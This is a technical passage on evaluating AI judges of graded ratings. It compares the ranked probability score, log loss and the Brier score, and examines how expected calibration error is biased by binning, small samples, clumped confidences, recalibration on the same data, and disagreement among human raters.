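| Log loss | 13.56 | 3.62 | 17.44 | 2.67 |
| RPS | 14.76 | 2.68 | 17.81 | 1.99 |

The RPS did best in every comparison, and its area for cost was almost 30 percent smaller than the Brier score's on both data sets. But the test's design favours the RPS, because both measures penalise distant errors most and the RPS removes those errors first. If Galdran had measured exact-match accuracy instead, the Brier score or log loss would probably have done better.

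The experiment is better evidence for a narrower use, finding the predictions a person should check. The retinal image with the worst RPS had a true grade of 1, and the network had put most of its probability on grade 5. The image with the worst log loss also had a true grade of 1, but the network had placed it in grade 2. Someone with time to check only a few images would want to see the first one.

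### Wheatcroft's case against the RPS

The strongest objections to the ranked probability score (RPS) come from football forecasting, where Constantinou and Fenton (2012) recommended it in *Solving the Problem of Inadequate Scoring Rules* because a home win is closer to a draw than to an away win. They invented five matches, each with a result and two forecasts, and argued that one forecast in each pair was better. Of the scores they tried, only the RPS gave the better score to the forecast they preferred in all five matches.

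Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, replies that a single result can't show which forecast was better. In one of the invented matches, one forecast gives a home win a probability of 1, the other gives it 0.9, and the home team wins. Constantinou and Fenton prefer the first forecast. But if the true probability was 0.9, the second was exactly right, and a forecaster who keeps giving such wins a probability of 1 will eventually be wrong.

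Another match is more awkward for the RPS.

| Forecast | Home win | Draw | Away win | RPS after a home win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured by Constantinou and Fenton | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.097 |
| Alternative | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.100 |

The alternative forecast gave the actual result a higher probability and still got the worse score. Wheatcroft points out that even if a home win had been certain all along, the RPS would have rewarded the other forecast for the probability it put on an impossible draw.

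He argues that a score should depend only on the probability assigned to what happened, since the result is almost no evidence of how likely the alternatives were. That leads to log loss, which he calls the ignorance score.

His experiments measured how often each score identifies a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. In the first experiment, he took each pair of forecasts from the five matches, chose one at random as the truth and simulated a result from it. One forecaster always reported the true forecast and the other reported the wrong one. Log loss generally identified the right forecaster most often, and the RPS never had a clear advantage over the Brier score.

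The RPS did worst when the two forecasts for a home win, draw and away win were 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.60, 0.15, 0.25. Both give a home win the same probability, so a home win is no evidence about which forecast is right, and the Brier score and log loss rate them equally when it happens. The RPS gives a better score to the forecast with more probability on a draw, which adds noise to the comparison. Identifying the right forecaster equally reliably takes about 1.6 times as many matches with the RPS as with the Brier score, by a standard normal approximation.

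The second experiment used bookmakers' odds for 39,343 English matches. Wheatcroft converted the odds into probabilities, took one match's probabilities as the truth and gave the rival forecaster the probabilities from a similar match. When the two forecasts differed by at most 2.5 percentage points per outcome on average, log loss did best, then the Brier score, then the RPS. With larger differences, log loss still did best, but the Brier score and the RPS were about equal.

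This design favours log loss much as Galdran's favoured the RPS. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, when one of two sets of probabilities is exactly right, the most powerful test compares the probabilities they gave to the observed data, as log loss does. The result therefore doesn't show that log loss is best at choosing between two forecasters who are both wrong, and Wheatcroft concedes that this choice is subjective.

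### When distance matters to the user

Every judge is wrong to some degree, so the choice of score depends partly on which errors matter to its users. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) gives an example from wind power. Three forecasts divide the possible output into five intervals, and the actual output falls in the middle one. The scores below use the formulas for the Brier score and RPS given earlier.

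| Probabilities for the five intervals | Brier score | RPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0 | 0.24 | 0.020 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.6, 0, 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.040 |

Log loss is the same for all three forecasts because each gave the middle interval a probability of 0.6. The Brier score gives its best score to the forecast that spreads the other 0.4 most evenly. Only the RPS gives its best score to the forecast that keeps the other 0.4 next to the right answer, which is probably what a buyer planning around the forecast would want.

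Wheatcroft makes a good case that users with one decision to make should separately score the probability it depends on. For example, a gambler who wants to bet against an away win should score the probability of an away win, because the forecaster who is best at that may not be best overall. The same goes for a developer with a fixed pass mark. The RPS is more useful when different people will apply different cut-offs to the same grades, since it averages over all the cut-offs.

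Log loss also has a practical drawback for judges whose probabilities come from repeated runs. If a judge never gives a 2 in ten runs, its estimated probability of a 2 is 0, and a single human rating of 2 makes its log loss infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by setting a minimum probability, but the result then depends on the minimum they choose. The RPS doesn't need a minimum because it is never above 1.

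Choosing between log loss and the RPS won't always change the conclusion. *CORDIAL* (Wang, Wang and Halgamuge, 2026) used both to compare ways of correcting language models' ratings on five-star product reviews and a seven-step sentiment scale, with a minimum probability of 0.0001. With 20 labelled examples and the paper's main model, both scores favoured its correction over a combination of standard corrections.

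### The squared absolute RPS

Galdran also makes two criticisms of the RPS, and Lane repeats both in a list of its drawbacks. One is that the penalty for a confident error grows in proportion to the distance, whereas many people who grade diseases want it to grow with the square of the distance, as in QWK.

The other complaint is that the RPS favors symmetric forecasts. Suppose the true rating is the middle one of three. A forecast of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 has an RPS of 0.09, while a forecast of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 has a worse score of 0.1025, although it gave the right answer a higher probability. This complaint is weak because, as Wheatcroft argues, one outcome can't show which forecast was better.

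Galdran's remedy is the squared absolute RPS, which adds up the absolute gaps and then squares the total:

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\Bigl(\sum_{t=1}^{K-1}\bigl|F(t)-O(t)\bigr|\Bigr)^2.$$

This score reverses the order of the two forecasts, and it narrowly beat the RPS on all four measures in the removal test. But it isn't proper. Suppose people rate a certain kind of text 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. One judge reports these probabilities, and another gives a rating of 2 a probability of 1.

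| Human rating | How often | Penalty for the true probabilities | Penalty for certainty in a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Expected penalty | | 0.372 | 0.300 |

The judge that claims to be certain gets the better score, although it is wrong 60 percent of the time. Under the ordinary RPS, the expected scores are 0.21 for the true probabilities and 0.30 for false certainty. (The worked example in Galdran's paper divides by $K-1$ before squaring. With three ratings, this halves both penalties, to 0.186 and 0.15, and leaves their order unchanged.)

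The problem gets worse when people rarely choose the middle rating. If the true probabilities of ratings 1, 2 and 3 are 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, a network still gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting that a 2 is certain. The removal test couldn't have revealed this, because it only sorted predictions the network had already made and didn't check whether a network could improve its score by misreporting its probabilities.

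The cause is the sum inside the brackets, which equals the average number of steps between the human rating and a rating drawn from the judge's distribution. A judge can lower that average by moving its probability towards the middle. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (Haas and Hüllermeier, 2025) describes the same failure in a loss based on absolute distance. When three ratings are equally likely, that loss rewards complete certainty in the middle one.

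A general formula that Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026), in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, use for several scores shows what is missing:

$$E\,d(J,y)-\tfrac{1}{2}\,E\,d(J,J').$$

Here $y$ is the human rating, $J$ and $J'$ are two independent draws from the judge's distribution, and $d$ is the distance between two ratings. The first term penalises distance from the human rating. The second rewards spread, which removes the incentive to overstate certainty. If $d$ counts steps, the formula gives the RPS before division by $K-1$. If $d$ is 1 for any two different ratings, it gives half the Brier score.

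The formula can only partly meet Galdran's wish for a squared penalty. If $d$ is the squared number of steps, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the judge's expected rating and the human rating. This is squared score error before rescaling, which is proper but depends only on the mean of the distribution. Raising the number of steps to the power 1.5 is a workable compromise, because it penalises distant errors more steeply than the RPS does and is still strictly proper.

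### What happens when a model trains on distance?

Classifiers usually learn by minimising log loss, also called cross-entropy. Kim, Chung and Jang (2024), in *Calibration of ordinal regression networks*, explain why this can make a network overconfident. No finite output gives the correct rating a probability of exactly 1, so training keeps pushing the probability higher. Soft labels, a common alternative, spread some of the target probability over neighbouring ratings, but they can leave the network underconfident. Kim and colleagues combined soft labels with a penalty for probabilities that don't decrease on both sides of the correct rating. They report better calibration with no loss of accuracy on three sets of graded images.

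Haas and Hüllermeier compared several losses on 23 tabular data sets, including one based on QWK and the squared earth mover's distance, which equals the RPS when there is a single human rating. (Separately, researchers use earth mover's distance to compare a judge's overall distribution of scores with people's.) The table gives averages over the data sets. Lower values are better, and the RPS is not divided by $K-1$.

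| Model and training loss | RPS | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, cross-entropy | 0.387 | 0.541 | 0.067 |
| Neural network, squared earth mover's distance | 0.335 | 0.467 | 0.017 |
| Neural network, QWK | 0.409 | 0.568 | 0.070 |
| Decision trees, cross-entropy | 0.368 | 0.488 | 0.040 |
| Decision trees, soft labels | 0.353 | 0.493 | 0.045 |

Training on the RPS improved the RPS, Brier score and ECE. Training on QWK made all three slightly worse, although it raised QWK from 0.676 to 0.696. Soft labels improved the RPS but slightly worsened the Brier score and ECE. So a loss that accounts for distance doesn't necessarily improve calibration.

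The gain from training on the RPS is probably inflated. The network trained with cross-entropy also had a much worse log loss, 1.400 against 0.892, even though it was trained to minimise log loss. This suggests that it overfitted its training data, and better tuning might have closed much of the gap.

*Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification* (2024) found a trade-off between getting the exact label right and keeping errors small. Cross-entropy generally did best on a measure that treats all errors alike, while a loss that penalises distant errors more did best, on average, on distance-based measures such as mean absolute error.

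Haas and Hüllermeier still recommend cross-entropy when it matters which predictions are uncertain. For the models trained on ordinal losses, including the well-calibrated one, uncertainty estimates were worse at identifying likely errors. The researchers attribute this to the losses pushing predicted distributions towards a single peak. That shape is reasonable for age groups, which divide up a continuous quantity, but less so for human judgments. A well-written essay that misses the question might get a 1 or a 4 but rarely a 2, and a judge can't represent that if its predicted distribution can have only one peak.

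## How far can a measured calibration error be trusted?

In the ten-item data set, the judge gave its five ratings of 5 a confidence of 0.7 and got only two of them right. A perfectly calibrated judge would get two or fewer right out of five about one time in six, so the gap of 0.3 between confidence and accuracy could be due to chance. An ECE computed from human-rated texts is an estimate of the value an unlimited supply of such texts would give, and with small samples the estimate tends to be too high.

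### Chance alone produces a gap

Suppose a perfectly calibrated judge gives each of the $n_g$ texts in a bin the same probability, $p$. The observed share still varies around $p$ by chance. ECE ignores the sign of the gap, so shares that are too high don't cancel shares that are too low. The average gap is roughly

$$E\,|\bar y_g-p|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_g}}\approx 0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_g}}.$$

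If a perfectly calibrated judge gives 20 texts a probability of 0.7, the expected gap between 0.7 and the observed rate is 0.8 times the standard error of 0.102, or about 0.08. With 100 texts it is about 0.04. Averaging over more bins doesn't reduce the error, because ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so the gaps can't cancel. A judge with ten such bins of 20 texts therefore has an expected ECE of 0.08 even though its true error is zero. That figure would halve with four times as many texts in the same ten bins, but would double if the original texts were split into four times as many bins.

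The bias is much smaller for a badly calibrated judge. If a judge reports 0.7 and is right half the time, the true gap is 0.2 and the average measured gap in a bin of 20 is 0.203, because chance shrinks the gap about as often as it widens it. Small samples therefore make well and badly calibrated judges look more alike, since true errors of 0 and 0.2 become measured errors of about 0.08 and 0.20.

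Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated how large a sample it takes to tell a miscalibrated model from a calibrated one. With fewer than 500 items, they could reliably detect only errors above 10 percentage points. Detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 items, and few sets of human ratings are close to that size. These thresholds don't apply exactly to ordinary ECE, because they squared the gaps before averaging and took the square root at the end. In the Bridge study, a bin of 55 responses with a probability of 0.2 would show an average gap of 0.04 from chance alone. This makes the absolute errors hard to interpret, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between raw and corrected judges on the same responses.

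### Wide bins hide errors

Fewer bins reduce the noise but can hide real errors. Suppose a judge gives 100 texts a 0.61 probability of passing and another 100 texts 0.69. People pass 51 of the first hundred and 79 of the second. Both probabilities are wrong by 0.10, in opposite directions. A bin from 0.6 to 0.7 has an average prediction of 0.65 and an observed share of 0.65, so its gap is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.65 raises the ECE to 0.10.

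With unlimited data, binning can therefore only underestimate the true error. With limited data, the estimate can be too high or too low, depending on whether the noise or the cancellation is larger. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins that minimised the bias grew with the sample size.

*Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (Posocco and Bonnefoy, 2021) sets the number of bins to the square root of the number of items, as a simple rule. For 400 items, this gives 20 bins of 20 items each. At a predicted probability of 0.7, a bin that small is still noisy enough to produce a gap of 0.08 between that probability and the observed frequency.

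Researchers also have to decide where to put the bin edges. Equal-width bins divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, so if most of a judge's confidences are above 0.9, the top bin gets most of the texts and some of the others get hardly any. In a bin with four texts at 0.7, even a perfectly calibrated judge would show an average gap of 0.19 between confidence and accuracy by chance. Equal-count bins put the same number of texts in each bin, which avoids nearly empty bins but makes some bins very wide where predictions are sparse. In simulations based on image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins gave consistently less biased estimates of calibration error than equal-width bins.

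Even a small change in the number of bins can change how well calibrated forecasts appear. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) drew reliability diagrams for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, plotting how often it rained against the predicted probability. The diagrams differed drastically depending on whether they used 9, 10 or 11 equal-width bins.

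### Ratings and stated confidences come in clumps

Judges that output only point scores avoid the choice of bins, because a scale from 1 to 5 has at most five groups. But some of the groups may be tiny. In the essay study where no judge put more than 4.2 percent of its ratings in the top two levels, a sample of 200 essays would have at most about eight such ratings. If human ratings of eight essays vary with a standard deviation of one point, their average will typically be off by about 0.28 points from chance alone. This hardly affects the overall mean calibration error, which gives the eight essays a weight of 4 percent, but it makes the result nearly useless for checking whether the judge's top grades are right.

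Stated confidences also cluster on a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models to answer multiple-choice and mathematics questions and give a confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common numbers covered 78 to 92 percent of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68.4 percent of questions and was right on about 79 percent of those. That one value contributes about 0.684 × 0.21 = 0.14 to the model's ECE of 0.15, so the ECE contains almost no information about its other confidences.

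The models in this experiment answered questions rather than grading texts, but the same pattern appears in classification, which is closer to judging. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* that Qwen3-32B gave only eight distinct confidence values on a set of film-review sentences. It gave exactly 95 percent for more than half of the sentences.

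Equal-count bins can't handle tied confidences properly. If half the texts have a confidence of 0.95, several of the ten bins would have to start and end at 0.95. Some software merges these bins, so they no longer have equal counts. Splitting the tied texts arbitrarily is worse, because it can change the ECE even though the predictions and outcomes stay the same. If a judge gives 500 texts a confidence of 0.95 and gets exactly 475 right, its ECE is zero with all the texts in one bin, but about 0.02 if they are divided at random into ten bins of 50.

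Equal-width bins have trouble when a popular value falls on an edge. Here is an example with an edge at 0.90.

| Stated confidence | Texts | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | 0.82 | 0.08 too high |
| 0.95 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.04 too low |

If the software puts 0.90 in the bin below the edge, the ECE is (0.08 + 0.04)/2 = 0.06. If it puts 0.90 in the bin above, the two groups merge. Their average confidence is 0.925 and their accuracy is 0.905, so the ECE falls to 0.02. A prompt change that moved the judge's usual answer from 0.89 to 0.90 could have the same effect.

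The simplest fix is to give each stated value its own group, which makes the ECE 0.06 under either rule. The common values then have plenty of data, but values the judge rarely uses remain noisy. Another option is to spread the values out, as Merdjanovska and colleagues did by averaging the possible digits of the stated confidence, weighted by their token probabilities. On the film reviews this turned eight values into 630, which makes bins necessary again. The average ECE over four data sets hardly changed, from 0.235 to 0.234.

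The finer values help in choosing a cut-off. On the film reviews, with the original confidences, discarding the least confident 23.6 percent of predictions gave 97.9 percent accuracy, and the next available cut-off discarded 39.7 percent. With the finer values, discarding 28.1 percent gave 98 percent accuracy.

Clumping can even reverse a comparison between methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five methods by the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of predictions discarded. Confidence from four repeated answers ranked first when they joined the points with straight lines and last when they used steps. Steps are correct, because a cut-off can't separate predictions that have the same confidence.

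### Measuring on the items used for recalibration

If a team recalibrates a judge and then measures its ECE on the same texts, the ECE can be exactly zero. This always happens with isotonic regression, a recalibration method that replaces the judge's probabilities with observed shares that never fall as the original probability rises.

The method first sorts the texts by the judge's probability. Wherever a higher probability goes with a lower observed share, it merges the neighbouring groups and gives them their combined share. It repeats this until the observed share never falls as the probability rises.

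| Judge's probability of passing | Did people pass it? | Recalibrated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | No | 0 |
| 0.4 | Yes | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | No | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | Yes | 1 |
| 0.9 | Yes | 1 |

The second and third texts are in the wrong order, so they share a probability of 0.5. The text at 0 failed, one of the two at 0.5 passed, and both at 1 passed, so the calibration error is zero. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that this is true for any data, because each recalibrated probability is the average outcome of its own group. It would be true even if people had passed texts by tossing a coin. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that recalibration can't lower accuracy on the fitted items, so accuracy won't reveal the problem.

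The recalibrated judge assigns a probability of 0 or 1 to three of the five texts based on one or two outcomes, and it will almost certainly be wrong about some new texts. The remedy is to measure the error on texts that weren't used for fitting, but this requires setting aside some of the human ratings. With 200 rated texts, testing on only 100 increases the chance gap by about 40 percent for the same number of bins. Cross-validation makes fuller use of the ratings by splitting the texts into, say, five parts and using each part to test a correction fitted to the other four.

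### Subtracting the noise

Since the size of the chance gap is predictable, researchers can estimate it and subtract it. The usual correction works with squared gaps:

$$\sum_g\frac{n_g}{n}\left[(\bar p_g-\bar y_g)^2-\frac{\bar y_g(1-\bar y_g)}{n_g-1}\right].$$

Suppose a judge has a confidence of 0.7 on 20 texts and is right on 12 of them. The squared gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.01, but the estimated noise is 0.6 × 0.4/19 = 0.013. Subtracting the noise gives a slightly negative value, which counts as zero. If the judge is right on 60 of 100 texts, the estimated noise is 0.0024. The corrected value is then 0.0076, which corresponds to a gap of 0.087.

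The correction takes almost no computation, but it can't recover errors that cancelled out inside a wide bin or estimate the noise in a bin with only one text. Taking the square root to return to ordinary units also introduces a new bias.

Roelofs and colleagues propose a different estimator, which uses the largest number of equal-count bins for which the observed shares still rise from bin to bin. It was less biased than the subtraction method for realistic, miscalibrated networks and more biased for perfectly calibrated ones. They also used it to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers, and found the best one for seven classifiers, compared with three using standard ECE. But they determined which recalibration method was best by fitting smooth rising curves to the data, and their estimator also assumes a rising curve, so the comparison probably favours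 it.

### Isotonic reliability diagrams

Dimitriadis and colleagues use isotonic regression to measure calibration rather than correct it. Their diagram plots each recalibrated probability against the original one. Texts with the same recalibrated probability form a bin. Because the bins are set automatically, two people with the same data will draw the same diagram.

Dimitriadis and colleagues also use these recalibrated probabilities in Siegert's split of the Brier score. Recalibration lowers the binary Brier score for the five texts above from 0.15 to 0.10, so the miscalibration part is 0.05. When the observed shares already rise with the predicted probabilities, the miscalibration part equals the reliability term from Murphy's split.

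For rain forecasts in Niamey, a leading European weather model had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast. Splitting the score showed that 0.066 of it was miscalibration, which fully explains why the model did worse than the constant forecast. The model distinguished wet days from dry ones better than two of its three rivals, although both had better total scores.

The diagram can show how much of a departure from perfect calibration could be due to chance. Dimitriadis and colleagues simulate outcomes as if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, redraw the diagram many times and shade the range that covers 90 percent of the results. A curve inside this consistency band is compatible with perfect calibration. They can also draw a confidence band around the estimated curve to show where the true curve probably lies. Gneiting and Resin extend the method to averages,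 so it also works for a judge's expected rating and the mean human rating.

Isotonic regression assumes that higher predictions go with higher observed shares. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) warns that it gives worse results when this is false. In the ten-item data set, the judge was right 60 percent of the time at a confidence of 0.6 and 40 percent of the time at 0.7. Isotonic regression would merge the two groups at 0.5, giving a miscalibration part of 0.035, while the reliability term is 0.045. In a set this small the reversal could easily be chance, and merging would then be sensible, but a developer would want to know about a real reversal in a large sample.

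Other methods replace bins with smooth curves or running totals. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* compared ten-bin diagrams with smoothed ones and found the smoothed curves much more stable where data were sparse. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) sorts a judge's verdicts by predicted score, keeps a running total of the differences between outcomes and predictions, and divides the range of that total by the noise expected under perfect calibration. This avoids having to choose bins, but a perfectly calibrated judge still scores about 1.6 on average in a large sample, rather than zero.

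### V-ECE

Isotonic diagrams still fit and measure on the same texts, so they tend to overestimate the error. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid this with cross-validation. For each text, they use a recalibration model that they fitted without that text, and they need only one thing from it: whether the judge's probability is too low or too high. Their estimate for a yes-or-no event is

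$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,(y_i-p_i),$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the recalibration model gives a higher probability than the judge, −1 if it gives a lower one and 0 if the two are equal.

Suppose the judge assigns a 0.7 probability of passing and the true pass rate is 0.6. If the recalibration model correctly estimates that the true rate is below 0.7, a text that passes adds −0.3 and one that fails adds 0.7. The average is 0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.10, which equals the true gap. The average is the same whether the model estimates the true rate at 0.65 or 0.4. If the model wrongly estimates that the true rate is above 0.7, the average is −0.10.

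Mistakes by the recalibration model can therefore only lower the expected estimate, so on average the estimate is at or below the true error. For a perfectly calibrated judge, the expected estimate is zero regardless of the recalibration model. Berta and colleagues then replace negative estimates with zero, which can raise the average above the true error, but by at most about the size of the sampling noise. They also prove that no estimator can be exactly right on average. For a fixed number of yes-or-no outcomes, the average of any estimator is a polynomial in the true rate of yes outcomes, but the true error has a sharp corner where that rate equals the prediction, which a polynomial cannot have.

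One test of V-ECE used 176 yes-or-no classifiers for tabular data. New labels were drawn from the probabilities of a separate model fitted to real outcomes, so the true calibration error was known. V-ECE's estimate was typically a little over 80 percent of the true error, while standard ECE with 15 equal-width bins was usually too high, typically by about a third. A version of V-ECE with a simple three-parameter recalibration curve was about as accurate as the default version, which fits 40 sets of decision trees.

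V-ECE was less successful at ranking classifiers from best to worst calibrated. Several older estimators ranked them better for yes-or-no events, since an overestimate shared by all the classifiers doesn't change their order.

V-ECE may be most useful for graded ratings because it can check the whole rating distribution. It adds up the errors for all K ratings, and its recalibration model uses all K probabilities at once. The earlier three-step judge that passed the top-label, class-wise and threshold tests has a true error of 0.30 on this measure, and V-ECE could detect that error with enough data. On 168 classifiers with 3 to 26 categories, V-ECE recovered about 70 percent of the true error and did better than every other method tested. However, it does not account for the order of the ratings.

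None of the tests used language model judges, and the smallest test set had 915 items. With 200 human-rated texts, the recalibration model would have only 160 to train on and would get more directions wrong. The result would often be zero, which means only that the data contain no detectable error, not that the judge is calibrated.

### Putting an interval around ECE

A bootstrap interval shows how much the ECE might change with another sample. The analyst randomly draws a new data set of the same size from the rated texts, allowing repeats, and recomputes the ECE. After thousands of these draws, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

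If several responses answer the same prompt, the analyst should resample whole prompts rather than individual responses. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that their resampling assumes independent or at least exchangeable cases, but a judge that misunderstands a prompt will probably misgrade every response to it. With 50 prompts, four responses each, and a correlation of 0.5 between errors within a prompt, an average over the 200 responses is only as precise as an average over 80 independent ones. Resampling the responses separately would make the interval too narrow; resampling prompts widens it, but the interval is still unreliable with only a handful of prompts.

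The bootstrap adds to the upward bias because each new sample has its own noise on top of the noise in the original. For the perfectly calibrated bin of 20 texts at 0.7, the average gap rises from 0.08 to about 0.11. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports intervals with the lopsided shape this would produce. For example, one ECE estimate of 0.037 is near the bottom of its interval, which runs from 0.031 to 0.058.

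A confidence interval for ECE that excludes zero is poor evidence of miscalibration, because even a perfectly calibrated judge almost never has an ECE of zero in a sample. A better test simulates human ratings from the judge's own probabilities and compares the measured ECE with the simulated ones. Lane describes a general version of this called consistency resampling. With ten bins of 20 texts each and probabilities of about 0.7, a perfectly calibrated judge would exceed an ECE of about 0.11 only one time in twenty, so a measured ECE of 0.09 would not be unusual for such a judge.

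A comparison of two judges should use an interval for the difference between their ECEs on the same texts. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compared three sources of confidence, with ECEs from 0.036 to 0.043. The interval for the largest difference ran from −0.016 to 0.027, so the study couldn't rank the sources by calibration. Yet confidence based on agreement between repeated answers had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. These pooled figures came from somewhat different questions for each source, which weakens the comparison.

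### Collecting more labels for each text

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2024), in *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations*, consider collecting many labels for each item, so that the item's own label shares can replace those of its bin. They used a data set with 100 labels per item, which is more than most projects can afford. With only a few labels, the shares become noisy again. For example, if a text has five labels and the true share is 0.7, the observed share differs from it by 0.17 on average through chance alone.

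A cheaper alternative is to ask two or three people to rate each item on a continuous scale, in this case how likely one sentence is to be true given another. In a comparison of five classifiers, one of them untrained, the average error against these ratings put the classifiers in the same order as the calibration error against 100 labels. But a continuous rating reduces a distribution to one number, so different distributions can get the same rating. For the best classifier, the rating-based lower bound on the calibration error was 8.4 points, while the error itself was 14.4.

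### Why the Brier score needs no bins

The Brier score avoids these problems because each text has its own penalty. The average penalty in a random sample of any size is an unbiased estimate of the average over all such texts, though a smaller sample makes the estimate less precise.

The reliability part of the Brier score has no such protection, because it depends on the observed share in each group. Suppose a judge gives 200 texts a probability of 0.7, the true rate is also 0.7, and an analyst divides the texts at random into ten groups of 20. On average, chance adds 0.7 × 0.3/20 = 0.0105 to the reliability term, adds 0.0095 to the resolution term, and lowers the uncertainty term by 0.001. These errors cancel, 0.0105 − 0.0095 − 0.001 = 0, so the Brier score stays correct on average, but its parts show a calibration error and an ability to discriminate that the judge doesn't have.

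## What happens to these metrics when human raters disagree?

Suppose a large group of people rates a set of texts, and for every text, 10 percent of them give it a 3, 30 percent a 4 and 60 percent a 5. One AI judge gives exactly these probabilities for every text. Another is certain that every text deserves a 5. The first judge describes the raters perfectly, but whether it scores better than the second depends on how the researchers turn the ratings into an oracle.

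| Oracle | Metric | Judge that matches the raters | Judge certain of a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rating | Top-label ECE | 0.4 | 0 |
| Majority rating | Brier score | 0.26 | 0 |
| One random rater per text | Top-label ECE | 0 | 0.4 |
| One random rater per text | Expected Brier score | 0.54 | 0.80 |

The majority rating is always 5, so the matching judge's point score is always right. But its confidence is only 0.6, which gives an ECE of 0.4. Its Brier score is 0.1² + 0.3² + (0.6 − 1)² = 0.26. The certain judge gets a perfect score on both metrics, although 40 percent of people disagree with it.

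The majority rating is the wrong test for this judge's probabilities. Its 0.6 is the probability that one person gives a 5, while the probability that most of a large group give a 5 is close to 1. Testing the 0.6 against the majority rating is like testing confidence in an exact match against accuracy within one point.

The resulting error also depends on how many people vote, and adding raters can make a perfect judge look worse. With three raters per text and ties broken at random, 5 wins about 68 percent of the time, so the matching judge has an ECE of 0.08. With a hundred raters, 5 wins almost every time, and the same judge has an ECE of 0.4.

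### The disagreement floor

The matching judge still has an expected Brier score of 0.54 against one random rater. As in the proof that honest probabilities score best, the expected score is the sum of two parts. The first is the judge's squared distance from the raters' shares, which is 0 for the matching judge and 0.26 for the certain one. The second is one minus the sum of the squared shares, which is 1 − (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.36) = 0.54 for both. No judge can have an expected score below 0.54, because the second part comes entirely from the raters' disagreement.

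The floor is also the probability that two randomly chosen people give the same text different ratings. A team can therefore estimate it by having a second person rate some of the texts. If the two ratings differ on 54 percent of those texts, the floor is about 0.54.

Other metrics have floors too, but calibration error doesn't, because it compares averages over groups of texts instead of individual ratings.

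| Metric, against one random rater | Matching judge | Judge certain of a 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match accuracy (higher is better) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Brier score | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Ranked probability score | 0.083 | 0.125 |
| Squared score error, expected ratings | 0.028 | 0.044 |
| Top-label ECE | 0 | 0.4 |

Knowing the floor can change how good a judge looks. In the ten-item data set, the uncertainty term was 0.78 and the judge's resolution was 0.18, so the judge removed less than a quarter of the uncertainty. But part of that uncertainty might have been disagreement about the same text, which no judge can remove. If two people would give different ratings to 40 percent of such texts, a judge could remove at most 0.78 − 0.40 = 0.38, and this judge removed almost half of that. The data set has only one rating per text, so we can't tell how much raters would disagree.

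### The case against calibrating to majority votes

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) starts from the requirement that a classifier that predicts the raters' distribution exactly should count as perfectly calibrated. As the opening example shows, it doesn't when ECE is measured against majority votes. To get an ECE of zero, the classifier would have to overstate how much people agree.

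They tested this on ChaosNLI, a data set in which 100 people judged whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given a short context. Everyone agreed that "There is a man running" follows from a sentence about a man running a marathon. When the context was an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom and the statement was "The woman is sewing", the votes split 35, 31 and 34.

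The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model from before the chatbot era, on the same task. They compared it with an ideal classifier whose probabilities matched the share of raters who chose each label. They also tried temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's logits by one number to make its probabilities more or less extreme.

| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | The raters' own shares |
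|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Top-label ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Class-wise ECE | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Average distance from the raters' shares | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The ideal classifier had the worst ECE of the three. Its ECE of 0.25 means that the majority label received 75 percent of the votes on average. The gap would be smaller on most data sets, because ChaosNLI includes only items on which at most three of five earlier raters had agreed.

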